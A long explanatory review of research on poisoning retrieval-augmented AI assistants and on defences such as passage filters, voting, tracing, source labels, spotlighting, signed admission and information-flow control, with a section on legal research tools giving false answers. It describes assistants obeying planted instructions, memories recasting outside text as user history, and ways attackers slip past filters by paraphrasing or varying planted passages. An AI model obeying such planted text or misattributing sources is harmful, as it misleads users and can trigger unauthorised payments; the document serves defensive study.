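| Simple search for the question's words | 0.0% | 88.2% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

The method in the last row is a reference point rather than a serious defence, though it beat all four published filters until the researchers deleted the question. The researchers wrote their own versions of most of these filters from the published descriptions, so the originals might do somewhat better or worse.

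ReliabilityRAG looks for passages that contradict each other and keeps the largest set without a contradiction (*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026). The attacker had planted five passages that agreed with one another, so ReliabilityRAG probably often kept the planted passages.

TrustRAG's clustering was hardly affected because it detects the similarity between the five planted passages, which is also a feature of this particular attack. But on a set of financial documents it rejected two thirds of the genuine passages. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on the top five search results, all five were planted for 86 of 100 questions, and the filter left the model with no passages for 84. This counts as removing nearly all the planted text, even though the model then has nothing to answer from.

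A filter can also rank passages well and still make bad decisions. Most filters give each passage a suspicion score and reject those above a cutoff. An experimental filter that Kumar and Sahaym trained had learned to treat short medical passages as suspicious. When they padded the planted passages to a normal length with scrambled words, the filter missed 98.6% of them. Yet it still scored a randomly chosen planted passage above a randomly chosen genuine one about 95% of the time. A lower cutoff that rejected 5% of genuine passages would have missed only 32% of the planted ones. Reporting only the 95% would hide this failure, and 12 of the 21 evaluations did not report how many genuine passages the filter rejected at the cutoff it used.

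### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG is the voting system whose guarantee was derived in an earlier section. It has the model answer from each passage separately, then builds the reply from keywords that recur across the answers. Xiang and colleagues also made a version that votes on each token as the model writes. The model produces a set of probabilities for the next token from each passage, and the system combines these sets before choosing the token.

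Suppose nine genuine passages each give "60" a probability of 0.7 and "45" a probability of 0.05, while a planted passage gives "45" a probability of 1. The totals are 6.3 for "60" and 1.45 for "45", so the system writes "60". The planted passage can't add more than 1 to any total, however persuasive it is.

In their experiments, RobustRAG cut attack success from over 90% to about 10%. With no attack, it answered 71% of a set of news questions correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. But in Zhou and colleagues' tests, also with no attack, RobustRAG reduced accuracy from 69% to 57% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 78% to 54% on HotpotQA. The larger loss on HotpotQA makes sense because a model that reads one passage at a time can't combine facts from two.

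The loss also depends on how many answers must contain a keyword before the system keeps it. Bin Munir and colleagues first reported that RobustRAG cut attack success on HotpotQA to 1% but answered only 5% of the questions correctly. With a different threshold, attack success was 3% and accuracy was 67%, though they tested only 30 questions. They could not reproduce the 5% accuracy when they reran the original setting on the smaller sample, so that figure is weak evidence against voting.

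Using several models does not give the same protection as separating the passages, because the models all read the same false evidence. When Mohanty and colleagues gave three models from different companies the same thoroughly poisoned context, the models' agreement score was 0.96 out of 1 and the attack succeeded about 99% of the time. The researchers expected the whole system to work as long as planted passages were a minority, but the attack succeeded 13% of the time with one planted passage in five and 42% with two.

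### Tracing a false answer to its source

Tracing usually begins after someone has noticed a bad answer. The RAGForensics system, for example, takes the suspect answer and has a language model look for the texts responsible. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which does the tracing before the assistant replies.

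TRACE measures how strongly each token in a passage pushes the model towards giving an answer:

influence of token i = ‖∇ log P("Yes, the answer is:" | passage)‖

The gradient ∇ measures how much the log-probability of that opening phrase would change if the token's embedding changed slightly. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each of the five retrieved passages, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and, in its balanced setting, keeps any phrase that appears in at least four passages. It then repeats the calculation with each of these phrases in place of the opening phrase. If the same influential words then appear in at least three passages, it raises an alarm.

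The recurring phrase is often the attacker's false answer, which the operator can then search for in the corpus. In a more sensitive setting, TRACE identified at least part of the false answer about 90% of the time on two sets of questions and more than 70% of the time on HotpotQA. With a small Llama model, TRACE took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with about 9 seconds for RAGForensics.

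TRACE's balanced setting detected about 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions. The false-alarm rate was 39% on 17 questions where at least three genuine passages supported the right answer. TRACE treats agreement between passages as a sign of an attack, whereas RobustRAG treats it as a sign of truth. An operator who keeps several pages with the same answer to strengthen the vote would therefore cause more false alarms in TRACE.

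TRACE can also miss an attacker who plants only one passage, because no other planted passage repeats the false answer. It needs access to the model's gradients, which operators who rent a commercial model usually do not have.

Once the operator has found the page, deleting it protects everyone who asks later, whereas a filter has to catch it again for every question. But if the system stores past answers for reuse, the operator has to delete those as well. Mohanty and colleagues point out that a stored false answer can remain after the document it came from is gone.

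### Four answers to every question

Most tests of defences count how often the attack succeeds with and without the defence. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, argue that this can hide the false answers that a defence causes. They generated four answers to each question:

- from the genuine corpus, without the defence
- from the genuine corpus, with the defence
- from the corpus with planted passages, without the defence
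- from the corpus with planted passages, with the defence

The researchers used 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's planted passages, and a small Llama model that read five passages per question. They kept the question, the attacker's false answer and the model the same with and without the defence, so they could see which answers the defence improved or made worse.

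The researchers first counted a reply as a success for the attacker if it contained the false answer anywhere. With one planted passage per question and no defence, 60 of the 100 HotpotQA replies contained the false answer. TrustRAG prevented 20 of these but introduced the false answer in 20 other replies, leaving the total at 60. A version of RobustRAG prevented 15 and introduced 15. Counting only the prevented cases would make either defence look useful, even though neither reduced the total.

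The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each reply endorsed the false answer. The table shows how many replies out of 100 failed each test, with one planted passage per question.

| Defence | HotpotQA: contains false answer | HotpotQA: endorses it | Natural Questions: contains false answer | Natural Questions: endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
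| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |

TrustRAG goes from useless on HotpotQA to clearly the best, and it overtakes RobustRAG on Natural Questions, because it often explains its answer at length and names the false answer to question or reject it. The researchers read the 40 HotpotQA replies that TrustRAG had changed. They confirmed 16 of the 20 false answers it appeared to prevent, but only 6 of the 20 it appeared to introduce. The other 14 replies mentioned the false answer without endorsing it. String matching therefore penalises a defence for telling the customer about a conflict, which an operator may want it to do.

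A small bug can change the ranking. An early version of the test saved only the first line of RobustRAG's final replies, so it found the false answer in 23 HotpotQA replies instead of 60.

The judge often gave no definite verdict on whether a reply endorsed the false answer, but when it gave one, it agreed with human reviewers 64 times out of 69. A defence can also score well by producing vague replies that endorse nothing. On 200 ordinary HotpotQA questions with no planted text, the judge gave no definite verdict on whether 147 of TrustRAG's replies were correct, compared with 80 replies without a defence. So although TrustRAG greatly reduced the number of false answers, it may also have made the assistant less useful.

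Warning the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence made things worse on both sets of questions. On HotpotQA, endorsements rose from 35 to 61. The reason is unclear, but such a warning doesn't help the model work out which passage is false. In the Beam tests, by contrast, a short policy sharply reduced obedience to planted commands. A model can recognise a command in a document without knowing whether the rest of it is true.

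### One planted passage or five

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that examine the retrieval scores and make the assistant decline to answer if the pattern looks suspicious. One detector measures the gap between scores. They set it to raise a false alarm on about 1% of ordinary questions.

The detector intercepted 59 of the 60 HotpotQA replies that contained the false answer when each question had one planted passage, but none of 96 when each had five. On Natural Questions, it intercepted 32 of 64 with one planted passage and 1 of 92 with five. A single planted passage tends to score much higher than the genuine ones, but when all five retrieved passages are planted, their scores are probably similar and that gap disappears. Allowing many more false alarms did not help.

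TrustRAG's clustering has roughly the opposite weakness, since it catches groups of similar passages but misses single ones. An operator could run both defences, though an attacker might get past them by planting two or three passages with different wording. None of these experiments tested the two defences together.

### Passages that mislead only together

A planted passage may be harmless until the model reads it alongside a genuine one. Suppose the shop's official page gives members 90 days to return goods, and a planted page claims that every online customer is a member. An editor checking the planted page for a false return period would find none, but an assistant that read both pages might promise every online customer 90 days.

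Dahal and Xiong tested this with 311 HotpotQA questions. For each, they wrote a passage intended to produce the false answer only when it appeared alongside a genuine passage. They compared the replies when the context held both passages, only the genuine one, only the planted one, or neither.

The false answer appeared in 27 of the 311 replies. In 17 of the 27, the planted passage alone was enough to produce it, so the false answer did not depend on combining passages. Only 7 passed the strict test, in which the false answer appeared with both passages and disappeared when the researchers removed either or both. With a different retriever, 2 cases passed this test, and with a larger Llama model, none did.

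These numbers are low partly because it is hard to get both passages into the context. The search returned the two together for only 149 of the 311 questions. The *InceptionRAG* attack described earlier did much better, but its attacker wrote both passages that had to be combined.

Judging documents one at a time is therefore good enough for most of the attacks that Dahal and Xiong tested. In the ordinary attack on HotpotQA with five planted passages, one of them alone was enough to reproduce the false answer in all 96 cases. But a one-by-one check, however accurate, will miss the rare attacks that really do depend on combining two documents, because neither document contains the false conclusion. To catch these, the operator has to check the passages the model will read as a set, or check the model's reply.

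TrustRAG, which compares passages, stopped 6 of the 7 strict cases. But it also introduced the false answer in other cases, so the total number of cases with the false answer rose from 27 to 37. These counts come from string matching, which exaggerated the harm TrustRAG did in the main experiment. RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately, also stopped 6 of the 7 strict cases.

### Attackers who know the defence

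Defences usually perform much worse than reported once the attacker knows how they work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences against prompt injection and against users who try to get a model to break its rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Four of the defences were filters that try to detect malicious text. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these and 71% of the time against the fourth.

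These figures are close to a worst case, because the attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, could see the suspicion score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, as one part of a larger defence.

Defences against planted falsehoods have the same problem, and attackers can often exploit it with much less effort. Mohanty and colleagues only had to leave the question out of their planted passages and add a title. Bin Munir and colleagues tested their own filter, TRIS, which groups passages by meaning and removes those that begin with the question's wording. Attacks on Natural Questions succeeded 3% of the time when the planted passages repeated the question and 32% when they paraphrased it. Paraphrasing had almost no drawback for the attacker, because the search still returned nearly all the planted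 passages. Having a model also compare each passage with its internal knowledge cut the 32% to 15%.

Few defences have been tested even this much. Xu and colleagues name only RobustRAG and RAGShield as notable examples of defences tested against attackers who know about them. *DenialRAG* (2026) tests five defences, including RobustRAG and TrustRAG, against a single planted document, and all five operate after the document is in the corpus.

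An operator comparing products should therefore ask who designed the attack in the vendor's test, and whether that person knew how the defence worked. A low attack success rate with PoisonedRAG's original passages may show only that the filter recognises those passages.

### What the defences cost

Every filter discards some good passages, which can help the attacker. On HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG succeeded 12% of the time against TRIS with its two quick checks and 31% when the model also checked every passage. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute the increase to the model discarding genuine passages needed to answer the questions.

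Defences that rely on extra model calls also take time and money. In the same researchers' tests, which retrieved 50 passages per question, RobustRAG needed 31 to 36 model calls per question. The two quick checks in TRIS took about a third of a second, and the only model call was the one that wrote the answer. Having a model check each passage added 16 to 19 seconds, which is too slow for most customer chats.

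If the assistant declines to answer whenever a detector flags a question's search results, false alarms become wrong refusals. Suppose customers ask a shop's assistant 10,000 questions a month and the search returns planted text for 10 of them. With TRACE's detector at its balanced setting, the assistant would catch about 9 of the 10 attacks and refuse about 1,300 ordinary questions. With the score-gap detector, which has a 1% false-alarm rate, it would refuse about 100 ordinary questions, but it might catch none of the attacks if the attacker had planted several passages for each question.

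An operator can reduce this overhead by running the slow checks only when they seem necessary. TRIS can skip calling the model unless its two quick checks disagree, which happened for 21% of HotpotQA questions. The shop could also reserve the slow checks for questions about payments or safety, where a wrong answer does more harm than a delay.

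## Tests of source labels and of rules enforced in code

A filter that reads only a page's text has trouble distinguishing a fluent falsehood from a true statement, but an operator often knows where the page came from and can attach a source label. The model may ignore this label, whereas ordinary code can use it to enforce a rule whatever the model concludes. For example, the label "customer review" might make a model doubt a claim about returns, while code could stop any text with that label from triggering a payment.

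### Which sources models prefer

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether source labels change what models believe. They used fictional people, places and products, so the models had no trained knowledge to rely on, and made 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a birth date. They attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, people or social media users, and asked 13 open-weight models which value was right. They then calculated

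source preference = P(answer A with labels) − P(answer A without labels)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without labels, and 65% when labels attribute A to a government agency and answer B to a social media user. Its preference for the agency is then 15 percentage points.

All 13 models preferred a claim with any kind of source to one marked as having none. The overall ranking put government first, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

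Many operators would be happy with that ranking, but repetition could reverse it. When the social media user's table appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's, and preferences shifted by an average of 30 points. Two copies from two different users shifted preferences by 34 points. When the researchers named both users above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's table. The number of copies therefore mattered much more than the number of sources.

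Removing exact duplicates would solve the problem in this test, as Schuster and colleagues acknowledge, but real documents often repeat a claim in different words. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, though usually not enough. The researchers then trained Gemma-3-4B, a small model, to give the same answer whether a table appeared once or twice, and also prompted it to consider credibility. Before training, repeating an unsourced claim shifted the model's preference 45.9 points away from a government source. Afterwards the shift was 9.6 points, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. They tested this on only one model, which had to choose between two answers, so the method may work less well when a model writes its own answer.

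Asking a model which sources it rates as credible does not reliably show which ones it will favour when answering. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model rated one source as more credible but favoured the other in its answers. The models also rarely indicated that they could not determine which source was right. Nine of the 13 gave the option "Can't be answered" an average probability below 13%.

A model can also take a source label from the page itself. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed models screenshots of news articles and changed only the newspaper's name. One model's odds of calling the source credible were about 55,000 times higher for the New York Times than for the National Enquirer. A large difference is reasonable because the question was about the source, but a trusted name also outweighed warning signs in the article. Anyone can copy a newspaper's name onto a page,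 so operators should base their labels on their own records.

### Estimating credibility from agreement

Many documents arrive without a useful label. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, estimate credibility from how closely the retrieved documents agree. They imagine an unseen true document and score each real one by how close its embedding is to the true one's. Nobody can measure that distance directly, but if the documents' errors are independent, the distances between three documents A, B and C are enough to work it out:

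A's distance from the truth = ½ × (AB + AC − BC)

Every distance here is an average squared distance. Suppose A and B are 2 apart, and C is 6 from each of them. Then A and B are each 1 from the truth, and C is 5 from it. The credibility score is one divided by the distance from the truth, so A and B score 1 and C scores 0.2.

The system can label each document for the model in words, as having low, medium or high credibility. This raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 43% to 50% for Mistral 7B, but lowered it from 27% to 23% for Gemma 7B. On PopQA, Gemma's accuracy rose from 49% to 70%. Some of the gain may come from another part of the method, which prompts the model several times and keeps the answer closest to the others.

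Adila and colleagues warn that the scores can fail when more than half the retrieved documents are unreliable. PoisonedRAG's five planted passages create that situation. Because one attacker wrote all five, they also violate the assumption that errors are independent. As with voting, two outdated pages can outweigh a current one.

### Marking untrusted text as data

Some labels are meant only to mark a passage as data rather than instructions. Hines and colleagues proposed this technique, called spotlighting, in 2024. In the version that *No More, No Less* (2026) describes, code puts a random marker before and after any outside text, and the instructions tell the model never to obey anything between the markers. Stronger versions repeat a mark throughout the text or encode all of it. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) points out that these don't suit files the assistant has to edit later,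 because the changes would interfere with its edits.

According to *AgentShield* (2026), spotlighting roughly halved attack success in the original tests on GPT-3.5. *AgentShield* tested the version with markers on four models that used tools, and three showed no benefit or did worse. One of the four, GPT-5-mini, resisted every attack with or without the markers, so the test could not have shown a benefit for that model. In *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026), nearly every attack succeeded despite spotlighting. But the assistant in that set-up completed only 9 of 120 harmless tasks even without the markers, so this is weak evidence about an assistant that works properly.

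The similar policy in the Beam tests worked much better, but on different models and against a single fixed message.

Training a model to recognise the markers seems to work better than explaining them in a prompt. In *LTBD* (2026), four small models with trained markers obeyed planted instructions at most 0.48% of the time, even when the attacker forged the markers. However, the training had included the same kinds of forgery. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) prevented outside text from producing the genuine markers that separate parts of the context. This cut the success rate of fixed attacks by up to 51.8 percentage points, but by at most 12.2 points when the attacker searched for substitutes for the markers.

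Spotlighting offers no guarantee, because the model can still fail to follow the marks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) formalises this with machine-checked proofs that assume the attacker chooses when the model obeys. Under that assumption, a guarantee requires something outside the model to enforce the rule.

### Signed admission to the corpus

Code can enforce a label as early as admission. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, adapts a method that software companies use to check where their code came from. It works as follows:

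1. Code removes characters that a human reader cannot see and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. If more than 20% of the document was hidden text, the code blocks it.
2. The source signs the hash, its own name and the time with a private key.
3. At admission, code recomputes the hash and checks the signature. It rejects unsigned and forged documents.
4. Each accepted document gets a trust score, such as 1.0 for a statute, 0.8 for an agency's publication and 0.3 for a public comment.
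5. Every chunk inherits its document's label, and the assembled context takes the label of its least trusted chunk.
6. Legal and medical questions require a trust score of at least 0.8. A log connects each answer to its sources.

Patil tested a prototype on 500 Wikipedia passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 8% to 13% of the time, depending on the type of attack. The signature check alone stopped all attacks by outsiders, but it did nothing against insiders with valid keys, who succeeded 8% to 11% of the time. RAGShield therefore also compares each new document with the existing ones and flags it if it seems to contradict an authoritative source. With both checks, no attack succeeded.

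This test was small and simulated the signatures and the rival defences. The comparison checks alone stopped every attack, so the test does not show that signatures added any protection. Those checks flag a new document if it is similar but not nearly identical to an authoritative one, so they would probably flag most genuine policy changes too.

RAGShield did much worse when an insider edited existing documents, such as by changing a year from 1788 to 1789. These edits succeeded 17.5% of the time because the comparison checks examine only new documents. Patil proposes storing the hash of every approved document so that any edit triggers a new review. The number register in the RAGShield version described earlier might also catch these edits.

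Patil also offers a proof that, if a share *p* of documents have valid signatures, an outsider's success rate is at most (1 − *p*) times the undefended rate. This holds when every document must be signed (*p* = 1), because an outsider then can't add any. It doesn't follow for other values of *p*, because a single unsigned document can still rank first for the question the outsider chose.

### Trust as part of the search score

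RAGShield also multiplies each document's similarity to the question by its trust score. At the default setting, a public comment that matches the question perfectly scores 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. An official page needs a similarity of only 0.375 to equal that, since 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3. The official page usually ranks higher, even when the comment is the only document that contains the answer.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured this trade-off in a product from the author's own company, which stores an assistant's past conversations and searches them. The product adds similarity and trust instead of multiplying them, so a trusted text can outrank an untrusted one only if

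untrusted text's lead in similarity < trust weight × 0.7 / similarity weight

where 0.7 is the difference between the two trust scores. At the product's default weights, the right-hand side is 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The planted falsehoods, whose wording followed the questions, led by 0.32. They cut accuracy from 85% to 30%, and the default trust weight brought it back only to 32%, a difference that could easily be chance.

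Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 increased the limit to 0.544, and accuracy under attack rose to 47.5%. The researcher also tested these weights with no attack, but with the true answers stored under an untrusted label. Accuracy fell from 86% to 4% because the higher trust weight in practice excluded all untrusted text, so the search never returned a passage that held an answer.

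Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved passages can be untrusted, but has not tested this. A shop could use such a limit to pass only one or two customer reviews to the model, even if more matched the question well, which would leave room for the official page.

### Rules on what untrusted text can trigger

Information-flow control also tracks labels after retrieval and checks them before the assistant acts. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built one such system, FIDES (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). Microsoft released it for developers in May 2026 (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026).

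Each piece of data in FIDES has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the assistant combines data, the result is trusted only if all the data was trusted, and only people who may read all the data may read the result. Before each tool call, code checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow a payment only if no untrusted text influenced the decision, and an email only if every recipient may read the contents.

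Under a rule like this, a single untrusted email in the context would block every later payment. FIDES therefore stores the email's text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. If the plan depends on what the email contains, a second model without tools processes the text and replies in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An attacker may control that reply, but the policy can allow it because it contains too little information to convey a new instruction.

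Costa and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks paired with planted instructions. Against an ordinary assistant, 152 attacks succeeded. FIDES reduced this to 21 with its policy checks off and to zero with them on. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary assistant | Ordinary assistant with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
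|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The paper's headline claim is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic assistant subject to the same policy checks. FIDES completed only about half as many banking and messaging tasks as an unprotected assistant. A stronger model, o1, handled the variables better and raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%.

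Many of the banking tasks the assistant could no longer complete asked it to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy blocked because the file counted as untrusted. An operator could make some of these tasks possible again by labelling its own documents as trusted, provided it controls who can write them. Signed admission would supply those labels. Flow rules could then let an assistant obey a shop's policy page while refusing commands in a customer's review.

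CaMeL separates planning from outside text more strictly by having a model write the whole plan as a program before it sees any outside text. Willison (2025) credits the system to Google DeepMind in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the program uses a restricted form of Python and that code checks each tool call against the origin of its data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that developers must document every tool's output format in advance, because the plan has to handle results that the model has not seen.

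Other researchers have since run CaMeL on AgentDojo. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 and let a few attacks through. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies on, and a similar agent without flow rules did much better.

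Some code-enforced systems lose less. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested two systems that restrict which tools an assistant may use and how. No attack succeeded against either, and under attack they completed 59% to 60% of banking tasks and 87% to 89% of office tasks. In the set-up where spotlighting failed, the code-enforced system from *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* also stopped every attack and completed 88 of 120 harmless tasks. These figures come from different models and policies, so they don't give a general estimate of how much protection reduces task completion. Completion probably falls most on banking tasks because they so often end in an action that the policy restricts.

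Token use also varies. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested assistants that operate a computer through its screen. A CaMeL-style design added 1.88 times the tokens of an unprotected assistant. A FIDES-style design added 29.6 times, because it sent the full history back to the planning model at every step.

Flow rules can save employees' time, though. An operator that requires human approval for risky actions can skip the request when the labels show that an action is safe. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that this cut approval requests by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 with no loss in completed tasks.

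Dongol proves that planted text cannot make an assistant leak anything it would not have leaked anyway if, before the assistant first reads untrusted text, code permanently removes every tool an injected instruction could call. Removing the tools even one step after that text arrives makes a leak possible. The proof assumes that each injected instruction makes a single call and that the attacker chooses in advance when the model obeys. The guarantee covers only leaks, not other unwanted actions such as a payment to the wrong account.

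### A refund request under each kind of label

Suppose an employee asks the shop's assistant to handle a refund request for a particular order. The assistant reads the customer's email and the shop's policy page. In the email, the customer says that the headset is faulty and that a manager has approved a refund of $800, and asks for the money to go to a new account. The policy page allows refunds for faulty goods within 60 days, limited to the price paid and only to the original card. The order record shows that the customer paid $80 three weeks ago.

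If the operator only labels the email as low trust and the policy as high trust, a good model will probably offer $80, but nothing outside the model prevents it from paying $800. Signed admission confirms that the policy page is the version the shop approved. It doesn't affect the email, which never passes through the corpus.

A strict flow rule turns off the refund tool as soon as the email enters the context. This stops both the $800 payment and the genuine $80 refund, but the assistant can still draft a reply for the employee.

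A FIDES-style system can do better by having the model with no tools read the email and output only whether the customer reports a fault. Code then takes the price, date and card from the order record and applies the policy's limits. The email can affect whether the shop pays, but not how much or to whom.

The shop could also ask the employee to approve the payment, but the approval must cover the exact amount and account. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that needs approval to send a message. If the person approves only the use of the sending tool, an injected instruction can use up that approval on a different message. In the shop's case, an injected instruction could use approval for "a refund" to send $800 to the new account.

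| Set-up | $80 to the original card | $800 to a new account |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that the model reads | Possible | Possible if the email persuades the model |
| No payments after reading the email | Blocked | Blocked |
| Yes-or-no answer, with other details from the order record | Allowed | Blocked |
| Employee approves the exact payment | Allowed after approval | Blocked unless the employee approves it |

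If the headset works and the customer is lying, the yes-or-no system still pays the $80. The label correctly records that the claim came from a customer, but only inspecting the headset would show whether the claim is true.

### Trusted authors and lost labels

Trusted pages can be false too. If an employee forgets to update the returns page, its signature stays valid and it keeps its high trust score. If an attacker takes over that employee's account, the pages they publish get the same score. Stronger enforcement can increase the damage, because code that favours trusted pages will favour a false one over an accurate customer review.

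Labels can also disappear when a model rewrites text. Many assistants summarise old conversations to save space, and the summary may keep a claim but drop its source. For example, "The customer says a manager approved $800" can become "a manager approved $800". Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* with six small open models that were told to write helpful memories but were not told to track sources. In cases based on AgentDojo, 96% to 100% of the memories presented outside text as the user's own history or as an established procedure.

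To fix this, the researchers keep the labels in the software's own records, where the model can't rewrite them. Each claim in a summary gets the label of its least trusted source, and code checks that label before any risky action. In their tests, this stopped every unauthorised high-risk action while allowing actions that users had confirmed. The method depends on the records being correct.

An attacker may also try to earn a higher trust label by planting several texts that support one another. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues that code should raise a text's trust label only if at least two independent trusted parties vouch for the text, or if the user approves the particular action. Software that summarises a long conversation could also misstate what the user has permitted. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) therefore has the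 approval check read all the user's original messages in order instead of a summary.

### Actions and answers

Flow rules protect what an assistant does much better than what it writes. By default, the FIDES policy does not check replies to the user, because it treats them as harmless. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing an instruction to produce an empty summary. The assistant still performs the right actions in the right order, but the summary is useless. A stricter policy could also require replies to be based only on trusted text, but the assistant could then no longer summarise outside email.

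A planted falsehood gets through for the same reason. If a customer asks how long she has to return a headset and a false page gives 45 days, the assistant can repeat the error without calling any sensitive tool. For an assistant that only answers questions, flow rules can limit leaks of private data but do little to make the answers true. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* does not guarantee against biased answers and instead shows the user where the text came from.

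## What has been observed in deployed assistants

People who test an assistant already in use usually see only its answer and the links beneath it, whereas researchers running an experiment choose the documents and can see every passage the model reads. If the answer is wrong, the corpus may lack the right document or hold an outdated version, the search may have missed the document, or the model may have misread it. Each fault has a different remedy, so the operator needs to know which one occurred. Published audits seldom identify the cause directly, but their details often narrow it down.

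### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. Both sell assistants that answer from their own collections of legal documents. In 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval cut false answers in one of these products "to nearly zero".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three such assistants in spring 2024, asking each one 202 questions. They published the questions in advance so that they could not later pick the ones that made the tools look bad. They scored the answers by hand, counting an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. An answer counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, did not address the question or gave no source for its claims.

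| Tool | What it searches | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Cases, statutes, regulations and commentary | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Cases, statutes, regulations and editors' notes | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Guides by the company's own lawyers | 62% | 17% | 45% |

The last column divides the hallucinated answers by all the answers that were not incomplete.

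Ask Practical Law AI had the most selective corpus of the three, about 90,000 resources that more than 650 lawyers had written or chosen. It gave false answers about half as often as Westlaw's other tool, but only because it answered far fewer questions. Its complete answers were no more reliable than the other tool's. Magesh and colleagues attribute the many incomplete answers to the narrow corpus, which left out the cases and statutes themselves.

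The other two tools had access, at least in principle, to every document needed to answer the questions, so missing documents can't explain their errors. Most must have come from the search or the model. Some of the gap between their failure rates may be due to length, since Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, and a single false statement failed an answer. If Lexis's complete answers had been as long as Westlaw's, with the same rate of errors per word, about 31% would have failed instead of 21%, which would account for a little under half of the gap.

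The researchers also put the same questions to GPT-4 without giving it any documents, and it hallucinated on 43% of them, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Westlaw's tool, which appears to use GPT-4, hallucinated on 33%. Comparing the two is the closest thing here to a test of the same model with and without a collection. The ten-point drop is small, given that Westlaw has one of the largest legal libraries in the world.

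The comparison isn't exact, though. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it answer some questions it would otherwise have declined. The commercial tools' instructions are secret, as are any changes the companies made to the model.

These results are also old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading them with caution because the study seems to have tested earlier versions of the products. Newer models would probably make fewer of the mistakes described below. Outsiders have trouble checking this because legal vendors restrict use of their tools, and Thomson Reuters had not made Westlaw's assistant generally available for research.

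### Good documents, wrong answers

Many of the legal errors involved a real and relevant document. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for a rule about collateral on fraudulent loans, when the court had held the opposite. In another answer, it attributed a policy to a court that had only said one of the parties announced it.

Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a case in which the state's highest court had struck that law down. The cited judgment contained the correct information, but the model may never have received it. If the system had cut the judgment into chunks, the search could have returned the passage describing the law without the passage striking it down. Without a record of what the search returned, an outsider can't tell whether the search missed that passage or the model misread the judgment.

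A different Lexis error would have got past most kinds of curation. Asked about abortion law, the tool applied a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It took the standard from another case that discussed *Casey* and that no court had overturned. An operator who removed or flagged every overruled case would have kept that document, even though one passage in it was outdated. Expiry dates on whole documents don't solve this problem when documents often describe one another.

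The search can also return a real document that doesn't answer the question. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it returned a real but obscure case by another judge. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and the link did lead to a real case, so a reader who checked only that the case existed would have found nothing wrong.

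### New York's business chatbot

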